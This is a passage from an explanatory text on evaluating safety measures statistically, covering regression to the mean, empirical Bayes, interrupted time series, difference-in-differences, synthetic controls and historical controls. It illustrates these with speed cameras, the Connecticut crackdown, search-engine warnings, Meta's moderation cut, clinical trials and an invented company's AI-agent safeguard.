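| 52 fixed, urban Britain | Fatal or serious collisions | 39% | 24% |
| 164 mobile, urban Britain | All injury collisions | 26% | 19% |
| 164 mobile, urban Britain | Fatal or serious collisions | 52% | 18% |
| 56 mobile, Northumbria | Casualties | 32% | 7% |
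| 22 mobile, North Yorkshire | Casualties | 28% | 20% |
| 49 mobile, York and North Yorkshire | Casualties | 38% | 36% |

(In the British rows both columns already allow for the general trend. In the Newcastle rows only the last column does.)

As in Flanders, the correction is larger for the rarer, more severe outcome. Mobile cameras would look better than fixed ones at preventing fatal and serious collisions without the correction, but slightly worse with it. The difference is only slight even though mobile sites have no camera most of the time when drivers pass, and average speeds fell much less there than at fixed sites.

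The 22 North Yorkshire sites had 46 casualties before the cameras and 33 after. Thorpe and Fawcett attribute 4.5 of this fall of 13 to regression to the mean, 0.5 to the trend and 8 to the cameras. The decimals suggest more precision than the data support. With so few casualties, a difference of 8 could easily be due to chance.

In the later study, casualties fell from 339 to 209 over five-year periods, and the Newcastle researchers attributed about 120 of the 130 fewer casualties to the cameras. Such a small correction is plausible because chance affects a five-year record less than a shorter one, and because the police had placed some cameras in response to residents' worries or displaced speeding rather than crashes. But at some sites the "after" years include the pandemic, when people drove less, and a trend estimated from earlier years cannot account for that.

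Empirical Bayes corrects only for selection that shows up in the collision counts. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* that camera sites may differ from other roads in further ways that affect collisions. Earlier estimates ranged from no effect to a 55% reduction, and Graham and colleagues attribute part of this range to differences in method. They combined a model of collisions with a model of where cameras are placed, and estimated a 15% reduction.

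### Regression to which mean?

To get an expected count, the analyst needs a reference group, the set of units from which the protected ones could have come. Allsop quotes one analyst's complaint: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!"

Mountain and Maher used a predictive model, which gives each site its own μ. Maher explains the method in *Statistical Advice* (2013), a report for the Scottish camera programme. The model predicts collisions from a road's traffic, length and number of minor junctions. In his example, it predicts 6.12 injury accidents in three years on a rural road that had 8. With φ = 1.92, the prediction gets a weight of 0.24 and the record 0.76, for an expected count of 7.55. The record gets most of the weight because the count is fairly high and the model is not very precise, so the adjustment is small.

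Allsop objected that this model described ordinary roads. To qualify for a camera, a site also needed a history of speed-related collisions, a certain level of speeding and no better engineering remedy, and local engineers and police officers then chose among the candidates. He thought such sites probably had higher long-run collision rates than ordinary roads with the same traffic. If so, the model's μ was too low, the correction was too large, and the cameras reduced collisions by more than the corrected figures show. Mountain and Maher replied that speeding at the camera sites was typical of British urban roads, but this addresses only one of the criteria. Allsop seems right about the direction of the error, but he could not say how large it was.

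The invented company faces the same difficulty. Suppose the ten protected deployments all belong to a group of 30 that deal directly with customers, and that these 30 have a mean of 3 incidents and a variance of 6. Chance still accounts for half the variance, but the ten now regress towards 3 instead of 2. Their expected count is 4.5 each, or 45 in total, so the estimated reduction from the safeguard is 33% instead of 25%. Both calculations are correct for their reference groups. The company has to use what it knows about the deployments to decide which comparison is fair, and it should decide before it sees the estimates so that it doesn't just choose the one it prefers.

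A less obvious mistake is to leave the protected units out of the reference group. If each of the ten protected deployments had exactly 6 incidents and the company estimated μ and φ from the other 90, the mean would be 1.56 and the variance about 2.5. The expected total for the ten would drop to 32, and the safeguard would appear to prevent only 6% of incidents. Excluding the ten removes the worst records, which makes both the average and the spread look too small. Thorpe and Fawcett describe their control sites as similar to the camera sites but without the high casualty counts, which raises a similar concern. They also had no control data from North Yorkshire and borrowed sites from the Northumbria police area, though they report that these sites were acceptable according to statistical tests.

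Even with the right group, φ can be badly off. In 100 deployments like these, the variance has a standard error of about 0.9, so the company could easily have found 3 or 5 instead of 4:

| Variance among the 100 | φ | Expected total for the ten | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 33 | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.33 | 44 | 32% |

One or two extreme deployments can move the variance this much. The gamma assumption is also most likely to fail for these deployments. If a few deployments are bad for a reason the others do not share, such as a faulty tool, they will not regress nearly as far as the formula predicts.

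### A baseline that played no part in the choice

An analyst can avoid most of this modelling by using one period to choose the units and another to measure their "before" rate. The bias arises because the same unlucky months are used for both. If some time passes between choosing the units and starting the protective measure, the counts from that interval give an unbiased estimate of the earlier rate, as long as the underlying rate is stable.

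Maher reports a study of 906 road sites with an interval of at least six months between selection and treatment. Accidents after treatment were 43% lower than in the period used for selection, but 23% lower than in the interval. On these figures, nearly half of the apparent reduction was regression to the mean.

If the invented company's safeguard prevents a quarter of incidents, deliberately waiting another six months to introduce it would allow about ten incidents that it could have prevented. De Pauw and colleagues note that governments want to act quickly and that a delay may meet opposition. A delay is easier to justify if it would happen anyway, for instance while engineers prepare the safeguard for release.

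Older records can serve the same purpose if nobody used them to choose the units. Allsop obtained figures from six British camera partnerships for the three years before the official baseline period. Those sites had 757 deaths and serious injuries, or collisions causing them, in the earlier years and 910 in the baseline years, although the national total was falling by about 3.5% a year. Projecting the earlier figure forward at that rate gives 681, about 25% below the baseline figure. Lowering the expected numbers in the national results by 25% reduces the estimated fall in deaths and serious injuries from 47% to 29% at fixed urban sites and from 35% to 13% at mobile ones. When Allsop instead applied the empirical Bayes correction from the 216 sites, he got 30% and 10%.

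That agreement is encouraging because this check needs no reference group. Allsop warned that neither set of sites was representative. He finally judged the true reductions to be 35–40% at fixed urban sites and 15–30% at mobile ones. He based this partly on a drop of about 16% in average speeds at the fixed sites, which should by itself prevent around 40% of deaths and serious injuries. The transport department's head of statistics approved a later version of his approach, which divides the record into four periods, according to TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*.

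Lengthening the baseline reduces regression to the mean but may not remove it. The Flemish intersections still regressed with three years of data, although some road researchers have argued that the effect becomes insignificant with three or more. On rural roads in Israel, one-kilometre sections selected for having at least one accident a year improved by 40% in the following year when the selection used one year of data, 28% with three years and 14% with six. A long baseline also includes older conditions. Three years ago, the invented company's deployments may have run a different model for different customers.

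A check against older records could also mislead if incidents rose before protection because of a real increase in risk rather than chance. Suppose a customer began giving an agent riskier work in January, the agent's incidents doubled, and the company protected it in July. The low count from the year before would then make the safeguard look weaker than it is, because the riskier work would have kept the rate high without it. Empirical Bayes has the same weakness, since it treats each unit's rate as constant. The company can check the agent's workload for such a change, but it can't identify one from the incident count alone.

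### How sure the corrected figure is

Before the correction, the fall from 60 to 30 was about three standard errors from no change, but the corrected result is much less certain. Under the gamma model, the expected total of 40 has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the count in the second half-year would also vary by chance around its true expected value. Together these give a standard deviation of about 7.7. If the safeguard had no effect, there would still be 30 or fewer incidents about one time in ten. An approximate 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.49 to 1.14, so the safeguard might have halved incidents or done nothing.

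Even this interval is too narrow, because empirical Bayes estimates μ and φ from the data and then treats the estimates as exact. The estimate of φ in particular may be far off. Fawcett and Thorpe (2013), in *Mobile safety cameras*, reanalysed the 56 Northumbria sites and found that the method overstates the precision of its casualty estimates. They recommended a fully Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst gives μ and φ prior distributions, updates these with the data and averages the expected counts over all plausible values of μ and φ. This usually requires a computer simulation that draws thousands of possible values.

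De Pauw and colleagues list further advantages of the full analysis, including more complex models and valid estimates from smaller samples, but note that it requires considerable statistical training. It also needs priors, which can influence the result when there are few units. It does not solve the problem of the reference group, because the simulation still averages over the roads in that group even if they are the wrong ones for the comparison.

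For the invented company, allowing for the uncertainty in μ and φ reduces precision modestly. The standard deviation of the estimate of 40 rises from about 4.5 to about 6, and the interval for the rate ratio widens to roughly 0.47 to 1.19. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 incidents after the safeguard. Another half-year of counts would therefore narrow the interval more than better modelling of the first half-year, if nothing else that affects incidents changed.

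## Separating the measure from everything else that changed

After correction for regression to the mean, the estimated reduction at the invented company was 25%. That estimate is still valid only if the second half-year was otherwise like the first, but harm often drifts up or down for reasons unrelated to the measure. Suppose a harm rate falls by 5% every month because staff are gaining experience. Each month's rate is then 0.95^12 = 0.54 times the rate in the same month a year earlier, so comparing two successive years shows a 46% drop. If a useless measure was introduced between the two years, an analyst relying on this comparison would wrongly attribute the whole drop to it.

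A rising trend hides effects in the same way. If the rate grows by 3% a month, a measure that prevents 30% of the harm leaves the second year's rate almost the same as the first year's. An analyst can't tell a sudden change from a gradual one using only two totals, and so needs either more periods or a group without the measure, preferably both.

### The Connecticut crackdown

Connecticut's crackdown on speeding is the standard example of what data from more periods can add. It began on 23 December 1955, when the governor announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956, so the state clearly enforced the policy. But the governor's claim to have saved 40 lives depended on when the count ended. Cumulative deaths in 1956 were 22 below the previous year's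 at the end of June, one below at the start of September and 40 below at the end of December.

Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), plotted traffic deaths from 1951 to 1959. The fall after the crackdown was the largest in the series, but it was only slightly larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958 and less than half the size of the rise just before it, which suggests regression to the mean. The later years gave more support for an effect, because deaths had gone up and down before 1956 but didn't rise in any year after the crackdown.

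Campbell and Ross then added four neighbouring states, New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Deaths per head fell in all four in 1956, and Rhode Island's rate fell by more than Connecticut's without any crackdown. But Rhode Island's rate rose again over the next three years while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states combined widened every year. Regression to the mean can explain a drop from a peak, but it doesn't plausibly explain a gap that keeps widening for three years. The comparison is imperfect because drivers cross state lines. If the crackdown also slowed traffic in Massachusetts, the comparison understates its effect.

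The statistical tests were borderline. A colleague, Gene Glass, found a drop in Connecticut's monthly deaths that fell just short of significance at the 10% level. When he compared it with the same estimate for each neighbouring state, he got a one-sided p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. Campbell and Ross concluded that there was a sustained fall but "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused it. The verdict Campbell published a year later was less guarded. The widening gap is better evidence than the 40 lives, but over three years many other things could have changed in Connecticut and not in its neighbours.

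### A model for interrupted counts

An interrupted time series projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far later observations depart from it. For monthly counts, the usual model is

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Here t is the month, T is the month in which the measure starts, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The exposure term is an offset, which means its coefficient is fixed at 1, so twice as many agent runs mean twice as many expected incidents. The coefficient b is the prior trend, and e^b is the ratio of one month's rate to the previous month's. The coefficient c is the immediate change in level, and d is the change in slope. If the rate falls by a steady 5% a month and the measure has no effect, the estimate of e^b should be close to 0.95 and the estimates of c and d close to zero.

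The counterfactual is the same equation without the last two terms, so the rate ratio k months after the start is e^(c + d·k). A study that reports only the change in level can therefore mislead. If a safeguard immediately cuts incidents by 20% but the ratio then grows by 4% a month as attackers learn to get round it, the benefit is gone after six months.

All of this assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, and a short series is a poor guide to that trend. The invented company's ten protected deployments logged about 10 incidents a month in the six months before the safeguard. Even if those monthly counts showed no trend, chance alone would leave the slope so uncertain that the projected total for the next six months would range from about 24 to 151 incidents. With two years of earlier counts at the same level, the range would shrink to 44 to 81, which is still wide for judging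 a fall to 30. A projection from the six months used to pick the deployments would also start too high, because of regression to the mean.

The model should also account for seasonality and correlated errors. Harm often varies by season or day of the week, so a regular summer fall may be attributed to a measure introduced in June. Adding terms for the month or weekday adjusts for this, but requires more than one full cycle of data. Errors in neighbouring months also tend to be correlated, because an outbreak or a faulty tool can last longer than a month. Campbell and Ross warned that this autocorrelation makes the usual tests produce too many significant results. If the correlation between one month's error and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each further month, the standard error of a long-run average is about 1.7 times what a test assuming independence would give. One remedy is to use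 Newey–West standard errors, which widen the interval to allow for correlation between nearby observations.

Adding terms to the model cannot separate the effect of a measure from that of another event that happened at the same time. If an AI developer releases a new model together with a safeguard, either could explain a change in the series at that point. A second series that the measure could not have affected can help to decide between the explanations. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describe new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona, after which the trends in road deaths changed. El Paso, Texas, had no relevant change in its laws, and its monthly deaths showed no comparable shift around the month of either change.

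### Warnings on a search engine

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM Intervention* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) had the unusual advantage of combining an interrupted time series with random assignment. It examined warnings shown to people searching for child sexual abuse material on Ahmia.fi, a search engine for sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Ahmia.fi blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 banned terms and shows a warning with links to help, including an anonymous self-help programme. On 1 September 2025 the site replaced its old warning with a redesigned page whose wording changed from day to day. The study compared the 70 days before the change with the 70 days after it.

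The outcome was a share of a known total, so the researchers used a logistic model instead of a count model with an offset. The other terms were the same as above (a prior trend, a change in level, a change in slope and the day of the week), with Newey–West errors that allowed for seven days of correlation. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. The estimated odds of a click doubled at the launch (odds ratio 2.01, 95% interval 1.74 to 2.31). This estimate is close to the odds ratio of 1.94 calculated from the two percentages alone because there was no clear trend before the launch and no clear change in slope after it.

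The series can't show which part of the redesign mattered. The new page changed the text and also replaced a stack of panels with a single panel that made the help message more prominent. On every tenth day of the campaign, the site chose messages at random, including a neutral one, which helped to separate the effect of the wording from that of the layout. The neutral message got clicks on 12.17% of warnings. About half of the rise from 8.73% to 15.67% therefore occurred without persuasive wording, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues tentatively attribute that half to the layout. The other messages did better than the neutral one on the same days, with odds ratios from 1.12 to 1.76. Only the comparison between messages is randomised, so the estimate for the layout still depends on a comparison with the earlier period.

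The data don't clearly show whether the redesign reduced searching for abuse material. Banned searches rose by 15% after the redesign, but total searches rose too, and the banned share stayed at 15.8%. An analyst who ignored the rise in total searches would have wrongly concluded that the warnings backfired. The model's odds ratio for the banned share was 0.92, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13, so the data are compatible with either a fair-sized reduction or a small increase. The comparison is also with the old warning rather than no warning, so the result provides little evidence about whether warnings deter anyone.

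The same paper credits Ahmia's earlier interventions with a 57.7% fall in such searches between 2017 and 2024. A steady decline of less than 12% a year would produce the same total fall.

### Difference-in-differences

The invented company has 90 deployments without the safeguard, and they can show what else happened in the second half-year. Difference-in-differences takes the change among the protected units and removes the change among the unprotected ones. With ratios, removing means dividing:

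rate ratio = (30/60) ÷ (144/140) = 0.50/1.03 = 0.49

This is a reduction of 51%, slightly more than the naive 50% and much more than the corrected 25%, so adding a control group has brought the error back. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the safeguard both groups would have changed in the same proportion. That assumption fails here because regression to the mean pulls the ten down and the other 90 up.

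The solution is to compare each group with its expected count instead of its past count. The empirical Bayes formula that gave 40 for the ten gives 160 for the other 90, which keeps the total for all 100 deployments at 200. The 90 actually had 144 incidents, 10% fewer than expected. Something seems to have lowered incidents everywhere, perhaps a better model or a quieter season. If it lowered them equally among the ten, they would have had 40 × 0.9 = 36 incidents without the safeguard. They had 30:

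rate ratio = (30/40) ÷ (144/160) = 0.75/0.90 = 0.83

The estimated reduction is now 17%, or six incidents instead of the original 30. Using the control group made the estimate less biased but also less certain than the 25% was, because the common fall of 10% could be due to chance. If the group mean and spread are treated as known, an approximate 95% interval for the rate ratio is 0.52 to 1.32.

Difference-in-differences removes only what affected both groups. If the managers of the ten also got a stern email, the 17% includes the email's effect. If the safeguard drove attackers to the other 90, it raised their count, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. If the 90 copied what the ten had learned, the safeguard looks less effective than it is.

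The choice of scale also matters when the groups start at different levels. Suppose incidents halved in both groups, from 1.56 to 0.78 each in the 90 without the safeguard and from 6 to 3 each in the ten with it. If we assume the ten would otherwise have had the same proportional fall, they would have reached 3 anyway, and the safeguard appears to have had no effect. If we assume they would have had the same absolute fall, they would have reached only 5.22, and the safeguard appears to have reduced incidents by 43%. Trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on the other. Proportions are generally the more natural choice for counts that vary with use, but the analyst has to justify the choice rather than accept the software's default.

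### Testing parallel trends

Analysts test the assumption by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends before the measure began. They estimate the gap between the groups in each earlier period and check whether it changes, or they pretend that the measure started a year sooner and check for an effect before it actually began.

Such a check would have caught the invented company's mistake, if it had kept older records. With stable underlying rates, the ten would have had about 40 incidents in the half-year before the one used to select them. Their half-yearly counts would then have been 40, 60 and 30, and the sharp rise just before the safeguard, absent from the other 90, would have been a warning. Monthly figures from the selection period alone would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the company had used all six months to choose the ten.

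Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. With few incidents, the groups can drift substantially apart without the difference being statistically significant. Groups that moved in parallel before the measure may also diverge afterwards for other reasons, particularly if someone timed the measure to coincide with an expected change.

The assumption of parallel trends is easier to believe when the timing of a rollout had little to do with the outcome. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, found that petitions had followed parallel trends in all four countries before the tool arrived. The median petition grew by 54 words, or 49%, with access to the tool. The share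 of petitions that drew a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. They measured the effect of access rather than use because they could not reliably tell who had used the tool.

The main analysis used only Australia as a control, so anything peculiar to Australia in those 11 weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Australia held a national referendum during that period, on 14 October 2023. The referendum is unlikely to explain a 49% difference in length, but it might well have affected how much people commented on petitions.

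### When units adopt at different times

Staggered rollouts need care if the analysis continues after several groups have adopted the measure. Suppose a safeguard prevents 20 incidents in its first half-year and 40 in its second, and that each of two groups would have had 100 incidents per half-year without it:

| | Before | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, protected from the first half-year | 100 | 80 | 60 |
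| Group B, protected from the second half-year | 100 | 100 | 80 |

For years, the standard approach was a regression with one constant for each group, one for each period and a single effect for the measure. On these figures, it estimates that the safeguard prevents 10 incidents per half-year, although the safeguard never prevents fewer than 20. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of every two-group comparison in the data, including some in which the control group already has the measure. When group A adopts, its change relative to group B is −20, which is correct. When group B adopts, its incidents fall by 20, but group A's fall by the same amount because its safeguard is still becoming more effective, so the comparison gives zero. The regression averages −20 and zero to get −10.

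The error disappears if the effect is immediate and constant, but that is unlikely when staff must learn to use the safeguard or attackers learn to evade it. If the effect grows enough over time, the regression estimate can even have the wrong sign.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method avoids this by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. Its controls are only units that don't yet have the measure or never get it. The analyst then averages the effects using explicitly chosen weights. In the table, the method correctly estimates that group A avoided 20 incidents in the first half-year. It can't estimate the effect in the second, because every group has the measure by then. Corpus and colleagues likewise stopped counting when Australia got the tool. A company that wants to know whether a safeguard wears off therefore has to leave some units without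 it for longer.

### How far trends would have to diverge

Analysts rarely believe that two trends were exactly parallel, and Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed asking how far from parallel they could have been. The analyst finds the largest departure from parallel trends between consecutive periods before the measure, and assumes that departures afterwards were at most M times as large. This turns a single estimate into a range, which the analyst then widens to allow for chance. Another version, for groups that were already drifting apart steadily, projects that drift forward and limits how much its slope can change from one period to the next.

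Suppose older records showed that, after correction for regression to the mean, the invented company's ten deployments and the other 90 had diverged by at most 10% from one half-year to the next. With M = 1, the rate ratio of 0.83 becomes a range from 0.76 to 0.92. With M = 2, the range is 0.69 to 1.01, which includes the possibility of no effect. Before any allowance for chance, the safeguard still appears beneficial if the departure was up to about 1.9 times the largest in the records. The method can't determine whether the second half-year was likely to have been that unusual, so someone who knows the company has to judge.

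### Building a control from several units

Sometimes one large unit gets the measure, such as a state or an entire platform, and no other unit resembles it. The analyst can then build a synthetic control, a weighted average of unprotected units whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average follows the protected unit's history before the measure as closely as possible, then uses the same weighted average afterwards as the counterfactual. For Connecticut, the synthetic control might be half Massachusetts, a third Rhode Island and the rest New Jersey, instead of the four states lumped together.

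The method needs a long history, because almost any unit can be matched by luck over three or four points. The contributing units must be free of the measure, its side effects and any major shocks of their own. The protected unit also has to lie within their range, because an average can't be higher than its highest member. That rules out the method for the invented company, where no average of the other 90 could match the worst of the ten. Matching on a few noisy counts would also reintroduce regression to the mean.

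To judge whether a gap is large, analysts pretend that each contributing unit got the measure and compare the gaps, much as Glass compared Connecticut with its neighbours. With four neighbours, Connecticut would have the largest of the five gaps one time in five by chance, so a simple ranking cannot provide stronger evidence than that. Corpus and colleagues repeated their analysis with a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India, and got consistent results.

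A related method, the Bayesian structural time series, forecasts the protected series from its own past and from other series that track it, and gives a range of plausible values for each date. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses this method to study three changes to how Facebook ranks posts. The June 2016 change was meant to favour posts from friends and family, but by the study's estimate it led pages to post more political content.

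### Did abuse of legislators triple because Meta cut moderation?

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, scaled back its automated enforcement against threats, hate and harassment. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that abuse of members of Congress had increased sharply afterwards. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the House, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change, and classified them with language models. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* gives the overall counts. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* adds a figure that changes how they look, the total number of comments in each period:

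| | Before | After | Ratio of counts | Per 1,000 comments, before and after | Ratio per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 | – | – |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 | 10.9 and 13.9 | 1.3 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 | 0.8 and 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 | 3.1 and 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 | 7.1 and 7.1 | 1.0 |

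If those totals are right, most of the tripling comes from growth in comments. Abuse per comment rose by about 28%. Threats and hate rose by around two-thirds, while bullying did not rise, even though Meta had cut enforcement against all three.

Whether to divide by the number of comments depends on which effect is being estimated. Ynetnews attributes the growth in comments to Meta's decision to recommend more political content, which was another change of policy. Any comments the recommendations brought are part of the effect if a legislator wants to know what Meta's decisions did to her page, but not if she wants to know what weaker moderation did. The recommendations may also have brought in strangers who are ruder than a politician's usual followers, in which case even the figures per comment mix the effects of the two changes.

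The comparison used the same 100 politicians, the same platform and periods of equal length, but the political context changed. The earlier period included a presidential election, while the later one included the first months of a new administration. The two periods also covered different halves of the year, and there was no comparison group.

The record may also have changed. Moderation removes comments, so a later search finds only those that survived. Users could have written the same number of threats in both periods, with fewer deleted in the second. Ynetnews reports that Meta's automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million items, which makes this plausible. Legislators are exposed to the threats that stay up, so a rise in those threats harms them, but it would not show that users had become more violent. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*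 (2026) reports the same distinction in two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. If the CCDH researchers collected all the comments at one late date, the older ones had more time to disappear, which would exaggerate the increase.

The classifier is probably a smaller problem. Ynetnews reports that the classifier was about 79% accurate. If this means that 79% of the flagged comments were truly abusive, and that share was the same in both periods, the ratios are unaffected. It can't mean that the classifier was right about 79% of all comments, because it would then have made about 1.6 million mistakes, far more than the number of comments it flagged.

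Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). This doesn't refute the claim either, because comments on 100 politicians' pages are a tiny part of Facebook and could get much worse without changing a figure for the whole platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) did show increases in the prevalence of bullying and harassment, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and of violent and graphic content, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta had also relaxed its rules, and SMEX, a digital rights organisation, points out that fewer posts then count as violations, so a stable figure can hide an increase. The series is about to become harder to interpret, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI tools will help to measure prevalence in later reports.

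The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, made a similar claim about 30 Jewish members of Congress. JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy* reports a 500% rise in antisemitic comments, counted from 4 February 2025 instead of January. President Trump proposed that day that the United States take over Gaza, and this news could easily have contributed more to the increase than the change in moderation did.

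The moderation cut may still have done harm. Fewer removals should leave more abuse visible, and the rise in threats and hate per comment is consistent with that. But an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents goes too far when it treats the CCDH report as evidence of a causal link. The counts alone cannot separate the effect of the cut from the effects of the recommendations or the change of government.

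A better study would follow weekly abuse per comment over several years, including an earlier election, and check whether the rate jumped when enforcement changed or had already been rising. It would also need a control group. The most useful one is probably comments to the same 100 politicians on a platform that did not change its moderation or recommendations at that time, because the politicians were in the same news on both platforms. If abuse per comment there also rose by 28%, there would be no extra increase to attribute to Meta. If it stayed flat, the case against Meta would be much stronger. Instagram would be unsuitable because Meta owns it, and X would work only if its own rules and user base had been stable.

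An analyst could compare American politicians with politicians in a country where Meta kept its old enforcement, although the political climate there would be different. Another option is to compare types of violation within the same comment threads. Meta said it would keep searching proactively for illegal and high-severity content, so fraud, for example, could be compared with the abuse Meta stopped looking for. Both would increase with the number of comments, but a heated political argument would increase insults more than fraud. Meta could estimate the effect better than any outsider because it may still have records of deleted comments and could restore the old enforcement on randomly selected pages.

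## Using earlier cases as the control group

Some protected cases can't be compared with their own past. A patient has a given heart attack only once, and an AI agent that launches with its safeguard switched on has never run without it. Analysts usually compare such cases with historical controls, which are earlier cases that didn't have the protection. When the controls are simply the same hospital's earlier patients, the medical statistician Douglas Altman and his colleagues call the approach "seriously flawed", because nobody can rule out that something besides the treatment changed in the meantime.

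### How the groups drift apart

Better diagnosis can make survival appear to improve even if nobody lives longer. Suppose that a hospital sees 200 cancer patients in each of two periods and sorts them into early and advanced cases. In the second period, a new scanner reveals hidden spread in 20 patients whom doctors would previously have called early cases. Six of those 20 survive, whichever label they get:

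| | Survival, early cases | Survival, advanced cases | Survival, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 66 of 100 (66%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |
| New scanner | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 120 (13%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |

An analyst who carefully compares early cases with early cases, or advanced cases with advanced cases, will find an improvement. The physician Alvan Feinstein and his colleagues described this effect in lung cancer in 1985. A company can produce the same effect by moving its worst "minor" incidents into the "serious" class. If the moved incidents are milder than those already classed as serious, the average damage falls in both classes.

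Background care also changes, so later patients may get better nursing or newer antibiotics along with the drug under test, just as a later AI deployment may run on a better model. Differences in patient selection are harder to see. A surgeon who tries a new operation picks patients fit enough to survive it, while the old records include everyone. With historical controls, the doctor always knows the next treatment, and Thomas Chalmers (1981), in *The Clinical Trial*, warned that this knowledge can even influence how hard a doctor tries to persuade a reluctant patient to take part.

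Even a fixed definition leaves room for judgement. Chalmers cites a demonstration in which two skilled radiologists differed on about 15% of the same X-rays, and one radiologist differed from his own earlier readings almost as often. The X-rays of the historical cases were also read before the new treatment existed, so hope that it would work could not have influenced those readings.

### Treatments tested both ways

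The most direct evidence comes from treatments that researchers have tested with both historical and randomised controls. *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) compared such trials, and Altman summarises it as finding that historical controls consistently tend to give more optimistic results. In the figures usually quoted from the paper, which cover six therapies, 44 of 56 historically controlled trials (79%) favoured the new therapy, compared with 10 of 50 randomised trials (20%). Treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial, and most of the gap arose because the historical controls did worse than the randomised ones.

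Some of the randomised trials were probably too small to detect a real benefit, so the 20% may be too low. But small trials would not explain why the historical controls fared worse.

Thomas Chalmers and other colleagues then sorted 145 papers on treatments for heart attacks by how doctors had assigned the patients. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) reports how often the groups differed significantly at the 5% level, first in at least one factor that affects prognosis and then in death rates:

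| Assignment | Papers | Groups differed in prognosis | Groups differed in death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, concealed from the doctors | 57 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Random, possibly not concealed | 45 | 26.7% | 24.4% |
| Not random | 43 | 58.1% | 58.1% |

If each paper compared three independent factors, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference in 14% of papers, so the 14.0% is unremarkable. Chance can't explain the 58.1%. The middle row is also worrying, because those doctors randomised but may have been able to foresee the next assignment.

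These papers did not all test the same treatments, so some of the differences in death rates may reflect better treatments. Doctors may also be more likely to publish a non-randomised series when its result is striking. The 43 papers in the last row may not all have used historical controls. The imbalance in prognosis is better evidence of bias than the difference in deaths, because a treatment can't change how ill patients were beforehand.

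The use of historical controls was already declining in the 1970s. In Chalmers's count of therapeutic trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 22% used historical controls in 1974, but no more than 2% did in any year from 1976 to 1979. In 1979, 29% of trials still had no control group.

Chalmers thought that trials without random assignment almost always exaggerate the difference between treatments. Kunz and Oxman instead concluded that failing to conceal random allocation can make effects seem larger or smaller than they are, by as much as the effect itself or more. Kunz, Vist and Oxman (2002), in *Randomisation to protect against selection bias in healthcare trials*, added that nobody could yet predict which non-randomised studies will disagree with randomised ones.

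The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Kunz and Oxman covered many study designs, while comparisons with historical controls in particular tend to favour the new treatment when general care is improving. The bias can also favour the old treatment, for instance if doctors reserve a new drug for patients whom everything else has failed. An analyst therefore can't correct a historical comparison by reducing the estimated effect by a standard percentage.

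### The case for historical controls

In 1974, the cancer researchers Edmund Gehan and Emil Freireich defended non-randomised controls, arguing in part that they were more efficient. If old records already establish the control outcome, everyone in the new trial can get the new treatment. When the control rate is known exactly and n patients get the treatment, the variance of the estimated difference is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one patient's outcome. A trial with n patients in each of two groups has a variance of 2σ²/n, so it needs 2n patients per group, or four times as many in total, to match that precision.

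That calculation assumes the old control rate still applies. Gehan and Freireich proposed adjusting for known differences between patients, but Sacks and colleagues found that this barely changed the historical results where they could try it. The fourfold saving holds only if the remaining change in the control rate is much smaller than the effect.

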